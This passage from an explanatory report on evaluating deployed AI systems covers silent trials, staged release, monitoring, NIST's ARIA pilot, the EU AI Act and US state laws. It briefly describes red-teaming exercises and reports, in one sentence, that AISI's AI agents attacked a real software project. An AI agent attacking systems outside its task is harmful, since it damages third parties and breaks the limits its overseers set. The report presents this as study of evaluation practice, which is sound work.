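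Participants have changed more conventional projects too. Penda's clinical officers helped stop its AI tool from recommending tests their clinics could not do, and Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop age from its fraud model. The council also asked the city to abandon the project, but the city went ahead.

The usual criticism of participatory design is that organisations ask people for their views but keep the power to ignore them. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder and counted consultation as tokenism unless people had some assurance that their views would affect the outcome. An organisation can benefit from a consultation it ignores, because it can tell critics that it listened.

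Giving participants a veto would answer this criticism, but it would give power to a panel that may not represent everyone with a stake in the outcome. Nobody elected the 15 members of Amsterdam's council to decide for all residents. People who work shifts or care for children may be unable to attend, even if the system affects them most. As a more modest safeguard, the organisation can state beforehand which decisions participants can change, and publicly explain why it rejects any of their recommendations.

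### Institutional readiness

Even a tool that its users helped to design can fail if the institution lacks the staff or money to run it. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose a review of the institution that will receive a particular system, to be done alongside tests of the model. A team of technical, legal and frontline staff, with an outside reviewer, would check five things:

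- whether the institution has approved the system, trained its operators and fitted it into their daily work;
- whether it can obtain and share data that represent the people concerned;
- whether qualified staff can review the output, overrule it and refer people for help;
- whether there is money to maintain and retrain the system after the pilot;
- whether the use has a legal basis, including consent where necessary and a way to contest results.

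The team uses these findings to decide whether the institution is ready for internal tests, a limited pilot, wider use or none of the three. It does not add the findings up into a score. Some problems, such as having no legal right to share the data, may rule out any use, whereas a shortage of trained operators might only limit the system to a pilot.

The framework comes from two projects in a large, unnamed national school system. One project estimates children's body measurements from photographs to find those who may need a health referral. Developers collected data at one school and had an early model within two months, but getting approval and access to collect data at more schools took over six months longer. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see the risk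 scores, precautions against stigmatising labels, and a formal procedure for referring children to specialists.

These two projects show that institutional problems can hold back a technically promising system, but they do not test the framework, because Legara and colleagues derived its five checks from the same projects. In both, the school system's existing review process had also raised such concerns without the framework. Legara and colleagues say that independent teams need to try it in other sectors and countries before anyone can recommend it for general use.

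### Choosing a method

| Method | Gaps it is best suited to find | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mismatches | The task needs better performance than the data allow | Low; the related workshop took 90 minutes | Misuse, privacy and the team's own optimism |
| STCM | The tool clashes with daily work | Under two hours for the cards, plus planning | Problems not on the cards, and partner organisations that are absent |
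| STPA | Actions are missing or mistimed, or feedback is inadequate | High; it needs expertise and can take months | How likely each hazard is, and losses the analyst never lists |
| Participatory design | The designers have the wrong requirements | Varies; participants need time and some control over the project | People who don't take part, and technical faults that participants can't see |
| Institutional readiness | Staff, money, approval or a legal basis is missing | No published figures; the team repeats it at each stage | Flaws in the model, and public distrust |

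The last blind spot is public trust, which Legara and colleagues deliberately left out of their framework because a project team can't act on it directly. A city with enough money, staff and legal advice might therefore pass the review even if the people it planned to investigate rejected the whole idea.

No single method would be sure to find every problem in the invented medical practices. A readiness review should reveal that the nurses could ring only 36 patients a day. An STPA diagram would include the receptionists, so an analyst might ask what would happen if they stopped reading messages. Polish-speaking patients could explain that they describe their symptoms in Polish. A small organisation can't afford every method, but it can start with the cheapest one that addresses its most serious doubt.

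All these methods depend on honest information. A workshop based on the Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet would have had little chance of finding the fault.

### Do the methods reduce harm?

A method reduces harm only if a team identifies a real risk, changes its plans in response, and the change works. Most of the evidence concerns the first step. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools for responsible AI development. Most evaluations were small studies of whether people found a tool easy to use. Few examined whether the tool changed how people developed AI.

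Even the evidence about identifying risks is incomplete. Participants in the English workshops said they had thought of new problems, and Rismani and colleagues produced long lists of hazards, but neither study established how many of these problems later occurred. If most never do, a longer list may waste the team's effort, much as false alerts waste nurses' time.

There is less evidence that teams change their plans, and most of it comes from individual cases. The English council began including remedies in its project plans. Amsterdam changed its model, but the pilot was still biased, so changing a plan is not enough to prevent bias.

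Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education research, where governments have set standards for judging whether a new curriculum improves results. A similar test would randomly assign some AI projects to use one of these methods and others to follow their usual review, then compare what happened to people after release. It would need many projects, because serious harms are rare and projects differ greatly. Reinmund and colleagues could not get access to an organisation that would serve only as a control.

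The comparison would also have to include projects that teams cancelled. A method may do the most good when it leads a team not to build something, but nobody can then observe the harm that the system would have caused. Counting harm only among released systems would miss this benefit, as well as the loss when a team abandons a system that would have helped people.

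## Testing in use, monitoring and legal duties

Before release, a team can only predict how people will use a system. Tests with live data and real users show what actually happens, but each step closer to ordinary use exposes more people to the system's mistakes.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided the evaluation of AI into three layers:

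- Capability covers what the model and its parts do in isolation, such as how often a chatbot makes false statements.
- Human interaction covers what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe those statements.
- Systemic impact covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, such as a loss of trust in the news.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues consider capability tests necessary but insufficient, because such tests leave out the context of use. They also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most of these evaluations tested capabilities, and few covered the other two layers.

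A later review found a similar imbalance in measures of ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers, mostly published between 2017 and 2023. Of these measures, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, while only 25% assessed how users interact with the output. (Some measures count more than once.)

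The review also compared where researchers take measurements with where people experience harm. It found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to harm users experienced. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting them, and few papers discussed what score should be unacceptable. A developer can therefore report a better fairness score without knowing whether anyone is better off. Such measures can still reveal a hazard or help find its cause. The review's search ended in early 2024, before the randomised trial at Penda's clinics measured patient outcomes.

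### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than guessing. The developers found that the mix of infants' ages and affected sides had changed, as had the image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of live cases.

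Silent running can also expose broken data connections and mistakes in how developers selected patients, according to *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems. For example, a developer may have left out patients who went home within a day. A live model can't exclude them, because nobody knows yet who will go home that soon.

The main drawback of silent evaluation is the time it takes. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers hospital models that predict when patients will get worse, found that silent evaluations lasted from about two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. *Transforming sepsis management* points out an ethical problem too: a silent model may produce a warning that a doctor could have acted on, which complicates patients' consent. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found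 that silent trials vary widely and that formal guidance is lacking, so hospitals also have to work out their own procedures.

A month-long silent trial in the invented medical practices would have shown that there were 108 flags a day, only one in twelve of them urgent, before any patient had to wait because of them. The trial could not have shown that receptionists would later stop reading the messages, because they would still have been reading them at that stage.

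A silent trial also can't show whether patients do better, because the output affects them only if staff act on it. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as a way to choose a model before paying for a randomised trial. Many developers never run a randomised trial. *Transforming sepsis management* cites reviews in which fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices approved by the US regulator had been tested in prospective clinical trials.

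### User testing and staged release

User testing includes the people that a silent trial leaves out. *Reality Check* (2025) describes field testing as observing people while they use a system over several sessions in partly controlled conditions. This can reveal that users leave out important facts or misread the answers, as they did in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots. Field testing costs more than running a benchmark because researchers have to recruit participants, protect them from harm and interpret what they do.

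Red teaming is a form of user testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that a company's own red team may be too uniform, or may look only for harms on the company's list. The paper recommends public exercises, such as one that Singapore's media authority helped run in late 2024 on bias across nine countries and languages. Volunteers can find failures the company did not think of, but their results don't show how often ordinary users would meet one, because the volunteers are trying to cause failures.

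In a staged release, the developer or deployer gives the system to a small group first and expands only if the results are good enough. Real consequences now follow from the output, so a stage can reveal changes in behaviour such as the receptionists'. How rare a harm it can detect depends on its size. If a harm affects a share p of users, independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least one case among n users is:

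1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including a case. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 people. A large stage won't help if it leaves out the people at risk, such as children or patients who write in Polish. Somebody also has to recognise the harm, which is unlikely if the company counts only clicks and usage.

Staged release puts most of the risk on the first users and delays the benefits for everyone else. But the organisation can still stop fairly easily, especially if it has written down beforehand what would count as failure. Amsterdam had done so, and ended Smart Check after its pilot.

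### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring continues after the full rollout. A hospital can track what data the model receives, how many patients it flags, how often staff overrule it and what happens to the patients. A sudden change in the data and the number of patients flagged may mean a laboratory has changed a test. A slow rise in the share of alerts that staff ignore may mean they have lost confidence in the model.

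Missed cases are harder to find, because nothing draws attention to them. The model in the medical practices leaves 892 messages a day unflagged, and one of these is urgent. Staff checking a random sample would have to read about 890 unflagged messages for each urgent one they found. That is nearly as much work as the software was supposed to save, so the practices would probably check a small sample and accept a rough estimate of how many urgent messages the model misses. Outcomes can also mislead, because hospitals use treatment to decide who had sepsis, and sepsis alerts may change that treatment.

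Methods for monitoring AI in use remain immature. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops on the subject. The workshop report (NIST, 2026) records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, interprets the report as finding no validated methods or agreed metrics for such monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

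Incident reporting can pick up rare and severe harms that no test included. A single report takes little effort, and investigators can learn more by recreating the event, as AISI did after its agents attacked a real software project. But someone has to notice the harm and connect it with the system. A patient whose urgent message goes unread may never learn that software had sorted it. Staff and companies may also keep quiet to avoid blame. Reports alone also can't establish the rate of harm.

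### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to combine several kinds of test in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The applications had to discuss a television series without revealing spoilers, plan meals around a user's diet, or plan a trip. These tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious ones. A spoiler stood for private or dangerous information, an unsuitable recipe for failures of personalisation such as bias, and an invented landmark for any falsehood a model states confidently (NIST, 2025).

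Each application could go through three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer followed a fixed script, for instance asking the meal planner to adapt a barbecue for someone with a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to make the application break the rules it was supposed to follow, and field testers used it for their own purposes. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled for the red teaming in autumn 2024.

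Trained annotators then judged 508 of the dialogues. They recorded a violation whether an application revealed forbidden information or withheld permitted information. Of their 964 assessments, 185 found a violation and 111 were undecided.

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) analysed three of the applications using the annotators' judgements and the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. They converted all of these to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher scores mean a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable.

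| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The scores can't be used to rank the applications, because each had a different task and the researchers did not calculate margins of error. The meal planner did much worse on the script than with field testers, while the TV guide did worse with field testers than on the script. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the meal planner may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use. They also warn that the meal planner's high scores come from small samples. The overall score is the highest of the three, so one short script determined the meal planner's overall score.

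Results from the TV guide suggest that users can miss problems. Field testers' answers about whether it had revealed spoilers produced a risk score of 0, while annotators gave the field-test dialogues a score of 3.26 for rule violations. Someone who hasn't watched a series may not recognise a spoiler, although part of the difference could come from cases where the application withheld too much.

The pilot covered the first two of Weidinger and colleagues' layers but did not measure systemic impact. It showed that the three tests can be run together and can give conflicting results, but it did not show which one best predicts harm.

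In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described the ARIA programme as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems. ARIA is not a certification scheme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations on 18 September 2026, according to its list of publications. A related draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. An organisation that uses either guide still has to pay for the testing and decide what result is good enough.

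### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider".

Much depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use that the developer intends, including the specific context and conditions. The developer states this purpose in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour. A developer therefore cannot escape responsibility just by describing the purpose narrowly. For example, if the triage company sells an English-only product to practices in a district with many Polish speakers,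 it should expect some messages in Polish.

The Act divides the main duties for high-risk systems as follows.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks; use data that suit the intended setting; explain the system's accuracy and limits; design it so that people can oversee it | Follow the instructions; appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority; check that any input data it controls suit the purpose |
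| During use | Collect and analyse data on performance; correct failures to comply; report serious incidents to the authorities | Monitor the system; keep its logs; suspend use and alert the developer if it appears to pose a serious risk |

The developer normally has to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. A deployer that discovers one must tell the developer immediately, and then the authorities. A deployer can also take on the developer's duties. If a hospital adopts a general-purpose chatbot and changes its purpose to a high-risk one, such as emergency triage, the Act treats the hospital as the provider.

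Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, with an exception for critical infrastructure. The deployer has to describe:

- how, how long and how often it will use the system;
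- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- who will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The assessment covers many of the things that developers overlook, such as complaints, which the UWV tender left out. But the deployer only has to notify the authority of the results, and does not need its approval or the consent of the people affected. The assessment can also give false comfort about oversight, since people often can't catch a system's errors even when a policy requires them to.

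Most of these duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that these duties now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

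The Commission wanted the start to depend on when technical standards became available. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the final law has fixed dates instead, so companies may have to comply before the standards exist. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include the impact assessment and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Monitoring after sale and incident reporting are in a different chapter, but they depend on the same classification, so in practice they are probably delayed too.

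Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, including telling companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. The amendments also ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the ban starts on 2 December 2026 and covers selling such systems as well as using them.

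### US state laws

American states have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar law in Illinois that will require annual independent audits from 2028.

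These laws mostly do not regulate the use of AI in particular settings. SB 53 applies to companies based on their revenue and the computing power used to train their models, regardless of how customers use those models. A covered company's framework must address "catastrophic" risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Epic sepsis model is not a frontier model, and its errors affect one patient at a time. A general-purpose chatbot might well be covered, but its conversation with one suicidal teenager would not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

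States regulate some settings through other laws. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Such laws can specify precisely what a setting requires, but they cover only the uses that legislators anticipated.

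### Should duties fall on developers or deployers?

The case for putting duties on developers is that they know how they trained the model and can correct it for every customer at once. Epic chose to identify sepsis from billing codes, and no hospital could have changed that choice by using the model more carefully. If the duty to test had fallen only on hospitals, each would have had to repeat much the same study as Michigan's. Kennedy and colleagues add that most people who can do expert evaluations at scale work for AI companies. Businesses that build on those companies' models may lack the ability or the will to test them, and may just trust that they are safe.

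A developer can't know the details of every setting where its system is used. Epic could not have known how long each hospital takes to get a blood count, or which cut-off would suit each hospital's patients. The developer of a general-purpose model can't even list the settings where it will be used. If the law held the developer responsible for all of them, it might make the model refuse all medical or legal questions, which would hurt people who have nobody else to ask.

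The argument for putting duties on deployers is that they decide whether to use a system, how many people will act on its output and what happens to people when it makes a mistake about them. In Allegheny, for example, only the county could choose whether a prediction led to an investigation or an offer of help.

Deployers, however, often lack the information and staff to judge the systems they buy. A rural hospital may see too few sepsis cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely, and a small clinic has little power to make a large supplier open its records. A deployer may also know the setting well but lack good intentions, as the department that ran Robodebt did.

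Neither developers nor deployers should carry all the duties. Chen and Metcalf hold both accountable, along with regulators, and the AI Act also divides the duties. A sensible rule is to give each duty to whoever can prevent the harm most easily. Epic would then have to justify its definition of sepsis, and each hospital would have to justify its cut-off and staffing. But each party needs information the other may be reluctant to share, since a developer may prefer not to disclose its product's limits and a deployer may hesitate to report a problem that also reveals its own mistakes.

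Requiring developers to state their domain assumptions in the contract would reduce this difficulty. The triage company would have to write that nine in ten flags are correct if half of all messages are urgent. A practice that knew that only 1% of its messages were urgent could then see the problem before buying. The company would be at fault if it left the assumption out, but most of the blame would move to the practice if it read the assumption and went ahead without enough nurses.

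This would not help with assumptions that neither party has noticed, such as the assumption that receptionists will keep reading the messages. The first practice to discover the change could not have been expected to predict it. But once that practice tells the developer, the developer can warn every other customer and has no excuse for not doing so.
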